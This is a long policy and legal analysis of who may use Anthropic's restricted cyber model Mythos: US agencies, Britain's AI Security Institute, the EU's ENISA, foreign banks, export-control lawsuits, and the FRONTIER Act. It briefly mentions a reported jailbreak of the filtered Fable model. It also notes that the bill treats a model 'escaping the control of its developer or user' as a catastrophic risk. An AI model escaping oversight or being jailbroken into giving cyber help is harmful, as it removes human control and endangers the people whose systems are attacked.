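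CISA's directives are binding on civilian federal agencies. CISA could use one to make the Department of Agriculture scan a vulnerable system, but not to make Anthropic supply Mythos for the scan or a hospital in Kansas take part. The section also covers models only as security tools, so an agency could not rely on it to get Mythos for drafting reports or analysing budgets.

Money is another obstacle. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing appropriations and doesn't make clear how the government would pay for expanded services to states and local authorities. Even with funding, a small hospital might not gain much from its own account, since a list of 200 flaws is of little use to a single technician with no time to fix them. It would probably do better if CISA or a security company ran the model for it and helped fix the flaws.

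### Which officials may log in?

No public rule lists the officials who may use Mythos, at the NSA or anywhere else. On classified networks, the ordinary rules for secrets require users to have a clearance and a reason to see the information. Many thousands of people meet those requirements, which control access to data but do not determine which analysts should have a model that can write working exploits.

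Memorandum 11 sets no rank, job or qualification for an account, though it requires training for "relevant personnel" and holds commanders and agency heads accountable for how their staff use AI. The governance policy or the classified annex might set such criteria. The head of a civilian agency is legally responsible for the security of its systems and usually leaves accounts to the chief information officer. That control can apply to everyone at an agency, as it did in the February ban, when the personnel office blocked Claude across the agency and leaders at Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks for every user.

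The developer could impose its own limit. Anthropic already caps the number of approved users in the upper tiers of its cyber programme, but it is unclear whether those caps apply to agencies. Once a model runs on the government's own systems, the developer may not know who is using it. If an NSA analyst used Mythos to break into a former partner's email, Anthropic would probably see nothing, and the agency would have to use its own logs to catch the analyst.

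## Can foreign governments and firms get access?

Anthropic's first users of Mythos Preview, chosen in April, included one organisation outside the United States, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), according to Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026). Other foreign bodies have had to negotiate, and agreement with the developer has not always been enough. The US government can restrict foreign access through export controls, as it did for 18 days in June, or ask the developer to refuse it. The European Union's AI Act lets officials demand access to some models, but only to examine them. A government that wants to use Mythos to find flaws in its own systems still needs Anthropic to accept it as a customer.

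### Britain's voluntary agreements

AISI has no statutory power to demand a model. It receives models before release under voluntary agreements with the main developers, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Those agreements have given it access that ordinary customers don't get, including to versions of Mythos and Astra without their cyber safeguards.

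The June directive made no known exception for allied governments. AISI's staff are foreign persons, so the licence requirement covered them, and Anthropic had in any case switched off both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. On 26 June Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, but not Fable 5, and only to certain American organisations. The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) reports that these were more than 100 companies and institutions. AISI therefore probably had neither model until at least 30 June. Anthropic could lawfully have let AISI keep Mythos Preview, but it is unclear whether it did.

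The first known refusal came later, when no export restriction was in force. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* calls this the first time AISI had missed pre-release tests of an Anthropic model, and cites a Financial Times report that similar American organisations did get access. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, later told a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had not given Mythos 5.1 to anyone outside the United States.

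Three weeks later the problem also affected models meant for the general public. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

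If the official was right, the policy set the order of testing, and AISI could still have tested models after the Americans finished. That would fit GPT-6 Astra, which AISI tested shortly before its release on 3 September. It fits Mythos 5.1 less well, because foreign bodies still did not have that model after its release. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, blames the White House request for the Mythos 5.1 refusal as well. But Anthropic withheld the model about three weeks before the press reported any request, so either officials asked earlier than reported or Anthropic made the decision itself. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave AISI no explanation.

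In October, the US reversed its policy on giving Britain's AISI early access to AI models. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) describes the earlier policy as a request that developers not share models with AISI before release. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* says the policy "required White House approval first". The difference matters legally because no known rule required OpenAI or Anthropic to get that approval. It may have mattered less to the companies, since Commerce had shut down two of Anthropic's models in June.

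On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He had lobbied for the reversal, and he credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said, "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Neither government has published a commitment that AISI could cite if officials in Washington changed their minds again.

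| Model | Did AISI get it? |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Yes |
| Mythos 5, June | Yes, before release; probably not while the June directive was in force |
| Mythos 5.1, 1 September | Not at its release |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | Yes, before release |
| Gemini 4 Argon, announced 30 September | Yes; testing under way by 12 October |
| The model behind Mythos 5.2, 9 November | Yes, before release |

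### The EU's negotiations over Mythos

The European Commission, the EU's executive, began from a weaker position than Britain because it had no similar arrangement with Anthropic. After several weeks of talks and a meeting in San Francisco in late May, Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The Commission confirmed the offer on 1 June.

The two sides still had to settle how much access Anthropic would get to EU systems. Info.sk presents this as something Anthropic wanted in return. klaipeda.diena.lt's *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos“* describes it as access "through Mythos", which is easier to understand. If ENISA used Mythos to scan the software behind an EU database, the code and the list of flaws would pass through servers run by Anthropic or its cloud host. An American company would then hold a list of ways to break into that database,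 at least until the EU fixed the flaws.

The June directive interrupted the talks. Constantin writes that Anthropic had invited ENISA to join Project Glasswing, and that after the directive ENISA learned it would no longer get access. ENISA therefore seems never to have had Mythos, although some reports had said it did.

Lifting the directive did not immediately restore the offer. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that the two sides argued for months over the type and scope of ENISA's access, and that foreign institutions' access remained unresolved after the White House eased its restrictions. On 10 September, ten weeks after Commerce withdrew the licence requirement, the Commission announced that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it. Export controls can explain only 18 days of that delay. Anthropic may have been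 waiting for a signal from Washington, or the terms may have been hard to agree on.

The Commission's September confirmation covered only Mythos 5, and its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said ENISA would not get Mythos 5.1. ENISA received Mythos 5 three months after its release and nine days after Anthropic released Mythos 5.1. Anthropic then released Mythos 5.2 in November. By contrast, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that vetted US public-sector security teams can now use Mythos 5.2 on Amazon's government cloud.

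OpenAI seems to have been easier to deal with. According to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026), ENISA already had access to OpenAI's most advanced models and was testing GPT-6 Astra alongside Mythos 5. Both developers fall under the same US export law, so some of the difference must come from the companies' choices or from how officials treated each company.

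### What the AI Act lets the Commission demand

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate their own models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. BDM attributes ENISA's access to Article 55, which it describes as letting regulators examine such models, but the article gives ENISA no right of access.

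The Commission's own powers are in Articles 91 and 92, and it has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. For example, it might want to know whether Mythos could help an attacker shut down power stations in several member states. Under Article 91, it could require Anthropic to hand over its safety documentation and any other information needed to check that the company was complying with the Act. The request would have to state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline.

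If the documents did not settle the question, the Commission's AI Office could evaluate the model under Article 92, after consulting a board of member states. It could also start an evaluation to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission may appoint outside experts and demand access to the model through an API (the usual way software sends prompts to a model) or other technical means, including source code. The Commission would not need to hold the weights. A developer that refused could be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever was higher.

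The Commission probably did not use these powers to get Mythos. Anthropic made its offer in late May, two months before the powers became enforceable, and Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with the company. The approaching deadline may still have helped the Commission's negotiators, who knew in September that they could fall back on Article 92. Any help was limited, since they did not get Mythos 5.1.

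The powers also have a limited purpose. Officials could use Article 92 to measure how well Mythos attacks a simulated power station, but not to have it check the software of every power station in Spain. After an evaluation, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market, but it cannot order the developer to give more Europeans access.

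The June directive shows how EU and US law could conflict. If Commerce brought back the licence requirement while the Commission was demanding access, Anthropic would risk US penalties for complying and an EU fine for refusing. The AI Act contains no general excuse for a developer whose own government forbids it to comply, though the Commission must consider proportionality when it sets a fine. The US and the EU would probably have to resolve the conflict between themselves.

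### Does the Act cover a model that its developer keeps out of Europe?

The Act applies to a developer anywhere in the world that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. A developer does this when it first supplies the model for use in the Union as part of its business, even free of charge. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. If a developer kept a new model entirely inside its American offices, the Commission could not use Article 92 to get access to it.

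Mythos is a different case, because Anthropic describes Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as the same model with different safeguards. If Anthropic sells Fable to customers in Germany, it has put the underlying model on the EU market, even if nobody there may use the Mythos version. Anthropic could argue that the model without its classifiers is a separate product that it has never sold there. The Commission seems to have the better argument, because the Act distinguishes a model from the systems built around it, and the classifiers are separate AI systems. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines also treat a developer's further work on a model after the main training run as part of the same model.

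The Commission would still have to justify testing without the safeguards. It could point out that anyone who stole the weights would not face the classifiers, and that AISI already tests models without safeguards. Article 92 does not specify which configuration a developer must provide, and Anthropic might offer only the one it sells in Europe.

The table applies the Act's wording to five arrangements. The answers are interpretations of the text, and a court might disagree with any of them.

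| How the developer supplies the model | Can the Commission demand access? |
|---|---|
| It sells a filtered version in the EU and limits the unfiltered version to Americans | Probably, because the underlying model is on the EU market |
| It gives the restricted model to one European company free of charge | Probably, if it does so as part of its business |
| It lets nobody in the EU prompt the model but sells a code scanner there that runs on it | Probably; the Act's preamble treats a model inside the developer's own product as placed on the market |
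| It supplies the model only to customers in the United States | Probably not |
| It uses the model only for its own research and testing | No |

The scanner in the third row could be Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.2, if Anthropic sells that version in Europe. The fourth row may have an exception if an American security firm uses a restricted model to examine a German hospital's software and sends the hospital a report. The Act also covers AI systems abroad whose output people use in the Union, so parts of it might apply to the firm. But that clause would be a weak basis for demanding the model from its developer, because it concerns systems, while Article 92 concerns general-purpose models.

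A developer can avoid most of these powers by leaving the European market or by keeping a particular model out of it. Leaving would be expensive for a company with many European customers. Withholding a specialised model meant for a few dozen American defenders would cost much less, and such models are the hardest for European officials to see.

### Foreign banks and their supervisors

A bank in Frankfurt that wants Mythos to check its payment software has to apply to Anthropic, much as an American bank does, and its access may also depend on the US government's position at the time. Anthropic's expansion of the programme on 2 June covered organisations in more than 15 countries, so being foreign has not by itself kept companies out. But ten days later the June directive barred foreign companies from the two newest models, and in September no foreign company had Mythos 5.1. A foreign company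 in the programme could therefore be using an older model than its American competitors.

Financial supervisors need to know how many banks rely on the same vulnerable software and how quickly each could repair it. They have strong powers over banks but few over a company like Anthropic. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act lets supervisors oversee technology companies they designate as critical to finance. Their first list, in November 2025, included the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI. Supervisors can inspect a designated company and demand information about the services banks already use, but they cannot make it sell a new one. Britain has a similar system for critical suppliers, with the same limitation.

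The easier route is to ask a bank that already has the model. JPMorganChase has been a Glasswing partner since April, and the European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises its German subsidiary, J.P. Morgan SE. The ECB can require the subsidiary to report on the security of its systems, which could include anything Mythos found in them. Since May, Anthropic's terms have expressly allowed partners to share findings with regulators.

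The ECB would learn from this about flaws in systems that JPMorganChase had chosen to scan. It might then warn other banks that use the same commercial software. It would learn nothing about a program a Bavarian savings bank had written for itself, and small banks like that are the least likely to have Mythos. A supervisor with its own account could compare several banks on the same test, but each bank would first have to agree, or be legally required, to send its source code to an American company.

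### Does the framework allow sharing with allies?

The June order does not limit trusted partners to Americans. Nothing in section 3 prevents a developer from proposing AISI or ENISA as a partner, or officials from agreeing. The framework might be stricter, but the administration has not published it. In August Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify. The EU declined to comment, and the UK did not answer several requests. In mid-October Conner still listed sharing with foreign governments as an open question.

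The order's rules on who gets access first may explain the September request to OpenAI and Anthropic. The voluntary review gives the US government access up to 30 days before "other trusted partners". If AISI is one of those partners, it has to wait until that period ends, which is roughly what the Cyber Director's office reportedly asked for. But nobody has confirmed that AISI is a trusted partner, and the request also covered ordinary public models that may not have reached the order's cyber threshold.

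In October, officials agreed that developers could share unreleased models with AISI, so either the framework permits this or officials are willing to make exceptions. The Telegraph's report, as Reuters and NDTV Profit relay it, concerns only Britain, so a French or Japanese testing body could not safely assume that the same permission applied to it.

### The American case for limits

In June the administration reportedly decided that even the other members of the G7 would not get Anthropic's most advanced models. *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026), an article in the conservative outlet Human Events, quotes this explanation: "It's America making sure the technology is protected." The concern is reasonable, because every additional organisation adds accounts that someone could steal and staff whom a hostile state could recruit, and the FBI cannot easily investigate a suspicious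 employee in another country.

An ally might also keep the flaws it finds secret. If a foreign intelligence service used Mythos to discover a flaw in a popular brand of router, it could spy through the flaw instead of reporting it, leaving American users exposed. The NSA could do the same, but US officials at least have some control over what it does.

Foreign testers can also cause accidents, as happened when AISI tested Mythos 5 with internet access. But a misconfiguration by the testing firm Irregular led to similar incidents at American developers, so the accident supports strict rules for such tests more than it supports excluding foreigners.

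Protecting the model from theft is a weaker reason for refusing remote access, because AISI and ENISA can test Mythos on someone else's servers without receiving the weights. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told the Guardian that the developers themselves could not stop an adversarial country from stealing their models. If he is right, an attacker who wants the weights would do better to target Anthropic than AISI, which does not have them.

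A short American head start is easier to defend. The government needs time to fix its own systems before more people can look for flaws in them, and an ally that waits three weeks loses little if attackers do not yet have a comparable model. Longer delays do more harm. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre estimates that openly downloadable models are only four to six months behind the frontier, so ENISA's three months without Mythos 5 could have used up at least half of the time available for repairs.

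### The allied case for access

Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative, has argued that the administration should not have withheld Mythos from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia* reports that the June restrictions shut out Australian security agencies and Australians working on AI in the United States. The agencies already share highly classified intelligence with Washington, so it is difficult to argue that they cannot be trusted with access. David Wroe of Good Ancestors, an Australian organisation, welcomed her comments but understood why American companies and officials were careful about access.

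The practical argument for foreign access is that countries share software. A hospital in Lyon and one in Ohio may run the same database, and attackers can practise on a flaw that stays open in France. Defenders without the model could be at a large disadvantage. According to unwire.hk, some Glasswing participants reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. The contractor Booz Allen said that one analyst with Mythos Preview had reviewed eight working systems in 12 days, a job that used to take a larger team several months. Both figures come from participants in the programme, and Anthropic has not published how serious the 129,000 flaws were or how many have been fixed.

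Attackers can still use AI against Europeans who are denied access to Mythos. The EU detected an attack on the European Commission on 22 October that Regnier said had involved AI tools. WFTV's *A cyberattack using artificial intelligence targeted the EU in October, official says* (2026) adds that the EU's security team warned in November about ARTEX, a publicly available AI tool for finding vulnerabilities. Nobody has reported that the October attack involved a restricted model.

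However, American access already helps protect shared software. If Microsoft uses Mythos to find and repair a flaw in Windows, a hospital in Lyon gets the same update as one in Ohio. Exclusion most harms people who depend on software that no American company has a reason to examine, such as a national tax system or the program that controls French railway signals. The allies' case for access is therefore stronger for these local systems than for the shared ones its supporters usually mention.

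Finding more flaws would also be of limited use to organisations that cannot fix them. Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026) describes an ENISA survey in which 45 per cent of the responding companies that manage IT for other organisations needed over three months to install urgent fixes on their most important systems. Those companies might gain more from extra engineers than from another list of vulnerabilities. The British government has had some success in combining the search for flaws with work to fix them. Narayan said that two pilots using frontier AI had identified more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems, and that the teams had been working to patch them faster.

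## How can an access decision be challenged, and what would a statute change?

No court has decided whether the Commerce Department could lawfully deny foreign persons access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Commerce withdrew the June directive after 18 days, and the one customer known to have sued over it dropped its case about a week later. The next complainant will have little precedent to rely on, and its chances will depend heavily on whether it is a developer, a customer, or a firm that never got access.

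### A developer told to withhold a model

A developer that receives a licence requirement like Anthropic's can first appeal inside the Commerce Department. The export rules give it 45 days to ask the Under Secretary to reconsider, and the requirement normally stays in force in the meantime. An appeal by Anthropic would have gone to Kessler, who would have been reviewing a letter signed by his superior. Kessler later defended the directive before Congress.

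An access decision by Commerce is harder to challenge in court than most agencies' decisions. People usually challenge federal decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge set aside a decision that is arbitrary or poorly explained. Congress exempted the Export Control Reform Act from the main parts of that law, including its provisions on court review. So Anthropic could not simply have argued that Commerce had overreacted to a minor jailbreak.

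Two kinds of claim survive the exemption. The developer can argue that officials violated the Constitution, because courts don't read a statute as blocking such claims unless it clearly says so. It can also argue that officials acted entirely outside their statutory powers, but it must prove more than that they misread the law. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington heard this second argument from Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company on a Commerce Department trade blacklist. The court refused to suspend the listing because the company was unlikely to prove that Commerce had broken a clear and specific command in the statute.

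Anthropic's best argument of this second kind would probably have been that the government skipped the identification process that section 4817 fairly plainly requires. Judges could more reasonably disagree about whether a prompt is an export. But Anthropic would also have had to defeat Commerce's separate military-intelligence ground.

Anthropic could have argued that the directive was unconstitutional retaliation. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber skills, and that Defense Secretary Hegseth celebrated the directive as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. This is evidence of hostility, but Hegseth did not sign the letter, and Commerce could have pointed to the jailbreak that Amazon had reportedly found. Anthropic could also have complained that it had no chance to respond before the directive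 took effect. A similar complaint succeeded in the California supply-chain case. Commerce would have answered that the danger was urgent, and a judge would have needed to see Commerce's evidence to decide.

Anthropic is not known to have brought any of these claims. It negotiated instead and got both models back in less than three weeks, which a lawsuit might not have achieved.

An informal request is even harder to challenge. The Administrative Procedure Act lets a company sue over an agency's final action, meaning one that completes the agency's decision and has legal consequences. A call from the White House asking for a small preview has no formal legal consequences. If OpenAI had sued over the limit on GPT-5.6, it would have had to argue that officials coerced it in violation of the First Amendment, as the gun-rights group did in *Vullo*, and its public description of the limit as a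 request would have weakened that argument. Its case would have been stronger if it had refused and officials had then punished it, but few companies would want to risk punishment to strengthen a lawsuit.

### A customer whose access stops

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, sued in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada, so the June directive excluded them by nationality. Its American staff lost Fable along with everyone else. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* names Lutnick among the defendants and reports that Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, feared the government could do the same to OpenAI.

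Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable, which it called integral to its platform. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), it claimed that the directive went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Administrative Procedure Act. It asked the court to suspend the directive during the case and then cancel it. Legion's complaint described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Anthropic was not a party, and said it was grateful to the administration for working to resolve the matter.

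Legion could easily show harm, and a court order could have ended that harm, since Anthropic had withdrawn Fable only because of the directive. But the exemption for export controls was a direct obstacle to its claim under the Administrative Procedure Act. Legion also argued under the emergency powers act that Fable's answers were "informational materials," which the government may not restrict, but this claim was open to the objection that Lutnick had not relied on that act. Legion's claim that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the export statute was stronger on the merits but had to meet the demanding test in *Changji Esquel*.

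The government had not responded in court by 24 June. Commerce lifted the licence requirement on 30 June. On 7 July, Sawicki (2026) reported in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims. No judge ruled on the claims. Under the usual federal rule, a plaintiff that drops its case this early may sue again unless its notice of dismissal says otherwise.

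Legion might have been able to continue its lawsuit. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), a man challenged his place on the government's no-fly list, and the government took him off it during the case. The Supreme Court held that the lawsuit could continue because officials had not shown that they would keep him off the list. Legion could have made the same argument, since Lutnick had expressly reserved the right to restore the licence requirement. But few start-ups would pay lawyers to fight over a product they could already use again.

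A customer could also try to recover its losses. A claim against Anthropic would depend on the contract, and suppliers' contracts commonly excuse them when the law forbids them to perform. To get compensation from the government, the customer would have to overcome *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States*, a 1923 Supreme Court decision. During the First World War, the government took a steel company's entire output, and a customer with a valuable contract for some of that steel lost its deliveries. The Court held that the government owed the customer nothing because it had taken the steel, not the contract. Legion's position would have been very similar.

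When a developer ends a customer's access on its own initiative, the customer has few grounds for a challenge beyond the contract. The customer cannot rely on the Constitution, because it restrains the government and rarely applies to private companies.

### A firm left off the partner list

If Anthropic refused the bank's application for Specialized Access, the bank would have to prove that an official caused the refusal before a court would hear a claim against the government. This can be difficult. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), several social media users and two states argued that officials had pressured platforms into removing posts. The Supreme Court dismissed the claims because the users and states had not linked particular removals to particular officials, and the platforms had their own reasons for removing posts. Anthropic also has its own reasons for refusing applicants.

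The bank would be in a somewhat better position than those users to challenge a decision, because Anthropic says it reviews these applications with the government. The bank could use the Freedom of Information Act to ask Treasury and Commerce for messages about its application, though this request would carry the same risk of refusal as one for the framework. White House offices that only advise the president do not have to answer such requests.

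Even with proof, the bank would have to show that the decision was unlawful. The June order gives it no rights, and the Constitution allows officials to treat companies differently for almost any rational reason, including concern about a foreign shareholder. Refusing an applicant because of its political views would be a serious First Amendment violation, but a political party that suspected this would probably never see the evidence unless somebody leaked it.

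Firms that Commerce left off Annex A in June, by contrast, knew who had excluded them, because Lutnick's letter named the institutions that could have Mythos 5. They would still have had to overcome the exemption from ordinary review, and by the time they had drafted a complaint, the list no longer mattered.

### Does the First Amendment protect a model?

Courts may treat the parts of a model differently. The source code that engineers write has the best claim to protection as speech, since people use it to explain ideas. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged the rules that required a licence to publish his encryption program, and judges accepted that his source code was speech. The digital rights group EFF, which fought those rules, now argues that export controls on models raise the same concerns, although it accepts that real cyber risks may justify limited regulation.

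The slogan "code is speech" overstates the precedent. The appeals court later withdrew its opinion in Bernstein's case, so the opinion binds nobody. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) points out that courts have since looked closely at what software does and have often upheld limits on it. In one case, a judge let the government prosecute an engineer for exporting nuclear reactor simulation software despite his argument that code is speech. In any case, the June directive did not stop Anthropic's engineers from publishing code.

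Mark and Scher think weights are probably unprotected, because nobody discusses trillions of numbers one by one and the numbers instruct a machine, not a person. This would matter most to a developer that wanted to publish its weights, unlike Legion, which never had any. Such a developer could reply that researchers need the weights to check and extend each other's work.

A customer's most promising First Amendment claim concerns the model's answers. If a lawyer uses Fable to draft a brief, the brief is her speech, and the Constitution also protects reading and listening. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so the bank's Canadian employee in Toronto would probably have no claim. The Canadian engineer in Seattle would have one, because the Constitution generally protects the speech of foreigners who live in the United States.

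A court that accepted all this could still uphold a restriction. The government must meet a very strict test if it restricts speech because of its content, and an easier one otherwise. It sometimes passes even the strict test when national security is at stake. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let it forbid Americans to train designated terrorist groups in peaceful methods of resolving disputes. A ban on giving working exploits to foreign users might well survive. The June directive is much harder to justify because it also blocked ordinary uses, such as a Canadian accountant tidying a spreadsheet.

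Mark and Scher believe courts would accept a licensing system for models if it had the safeguards courts require when officials license speech: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a judge, and a duty on the government to justify each refusal. The June directive set no standards for getting a licence, and its presumption of denial put the burden on Anthropic. The export statute also ruled out ordinary court review. The lack of these safeguards is perhaps the best constitutional argument against the directive, but it works only if a court agrees that using Fable is protected speech, a question the Supreme Court has never considered.

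To get an order forbidding publication outright, the government must meet the strictest test, showing that publishing will surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. A judge granted such an order in 1979, stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government abandoned the case after a newspaper published similar information. An order against publishing a model's weights could likewise become pointless if a rival released a comparable model.

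### Has Congress clearly given Commerce this power?

Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear authority from Congress before they let officials use a power of great economic or political consequence. Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law before an agency could require approval for AI models.

Commerce could answer that the statute itself mentions is-informed letters. A letter about two products from one company may also look too small to raise a major question. But the letter's reasoning would let Commerce decide which foreigners may use any advanced American AI service, and Congress has never clearly given it that power.

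Judges may be less willing to apply the major questions doctrine to national security. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not let a president impose tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts relied partly on the doctrine, but only two other justices joined that part of his opinion. A challenger would do better to start with the ordinary meaning of "export" and "release" and use the doctrine as support.

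### Letters from Congress

Members of Congress have mostly asked for explanations. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Congress Demands Legal Justification for Fable 5 Export Controls* (2026) lists Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin as the reported signatories of the House letter of 18 June. They asked for the legal basis for the controls and what Commerce would require before restoring access.

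Lutnick is not known to have answered in writing. Kessler's testimony in July covered only part of what the members had asked, and he did not produce the technical evaluation. The five Democratic senators who asked in August for an account of access policy, and the Democrats who asked in October for the framework, have not received a public reply.

Officials can ignore a letter from individual members more or less indefinitely. A committee can issue a subpoena, but that normally needs the chairman's approval or a majority vote, and Republicans control the committees in this Congress. Congress can also attach conditions to Commerce's budget. The members who wanted answers would need more colleagues to join them for either step. Obernolte and Franklin, who belong to the majority, chose to write a bill.

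### What the bills would change

That bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced with four others on 23 July. It would give Commerce an emergency power over models and limit how the department uses that power. The Remote Access Security Act would instead extend existing export law to remote access.

The table compares both with what Commerce did in June, on the assumption that the ordinary rules of export law would apply to the Remote Access Security Act.

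| | Export law, as Commerce used it in June | Remote Access Security Act | FRONTIER Act, emergency orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Commerce | Secretary of Commerce |
| Trigger | An emerging technology, and a claimed risk of foreign military-intelligence use | A foreigner's remote access to controlled technology | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| Duration | Until Commerce withdraws the requirement | Until Commerce lifts the control | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days for a final one, renewable on a fresh finding |
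| Publication | None; Bloomberg published the letter | Control lists are public; letters to single companies need not be | Congress receives each order and a report twice a year |
| Appeal | To the Under Secretary; very limited court review | The same | Fast hearing, then the district court and appeals court in Washington |
| Status | Withdrawn on 30 June | Passed the House; no known Senate vote | In House committees |

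The Remote Access Security Act would settle the dispute over remote access in Commerce's favour, but it would not help a developer get a judge to review the evidence. Commerce would still need a valid control on the model itself.

The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable one that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model in one of three ways:

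- helping someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, with assistance that is not publicly available
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaping the control of its developer or user.

According to the Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary could order a developer not to release a model or even use it internally. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination, but the developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger was too urgent. The order would have to state its basis and what the developer must do to end it. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and wilful ones would be crimes.

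If the Act had been in force in June, Commerce would have had to explain how a jailbreak of Fable threatened a catastrophe on that scale. A handful of known, minor flaws would not have been enough. If the demonstration was as serious as Sacks claimed, Commerce might have met the test, and Anthropic would at least have known what it had to fix.

The emergency power would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But Commerce could still try to avoid that power and use export law by citing a different ground, such as diversion to a foreign intelligence service. Congress could close this gap by specifying how the new statute and export law fit together.

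The Act would also do little for the other two complainants. It gives the hearing to the developer, so a customer like Legion would depend on Anthropic to use it. An emergency order can restrict a model, but the Act has no procedure for choosing trusted partners or explaining a refusal to the bank. The Act might help developers considerably in practice, because a developer facing an informal request could more confidently ask officials to issue an order or drop the request.

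The FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader proposal, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to ArcaMax, Obernolte and Trahan released the 269-page discussion draft two days after Trump signed the June order. It included a three-year block on state laws about AI development, an idea that had already brought Trahan considerable criticism. The Office of Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act as part of the same framework. A separate proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, is about shutting systems down, judging by its name, and that power would not settle who may use a model that is still running.

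LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records no action on the bill, H.R. 9925, beyond its referral to two committees. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills that have not passed by then lapse and would have to be reintroduced.

### Auditors under state and federal law

State legislatures have concentrated on checking developers' safety work. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain publicly how they use outside parties to assess catastrophic risks, but not to hire an auditor. Illinois has taken up independent audits in SB 315. An auditor under laws of this kind can report that a developer breaks its own safety rules, but has no say over whether the developer gives the bank access.

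The FRONTIER Act would replace the state rules with a national system. Large developers would undergo an annual audit, and neither the auditor nor the developer could hold a financial interest in the other. The largest developers would also retain a verification organisation, licensed by Commerce, that could access their unredacted records at any time. If the organisation concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary.

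States could then no longer impose "new substantive obligations" on developers for audits, transparency or incident reports. Lori Trahan's office names the California and Illinois laws and New York's RAISE Act as targets of the clause, so it may also cover existing laws despite the word "new". States would keep their rules on how people use AI and on what their own agencies buy, but they could not try stricter audits while Congress and Commerce worked out the national version.

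### How the law handles dangerous pathogens

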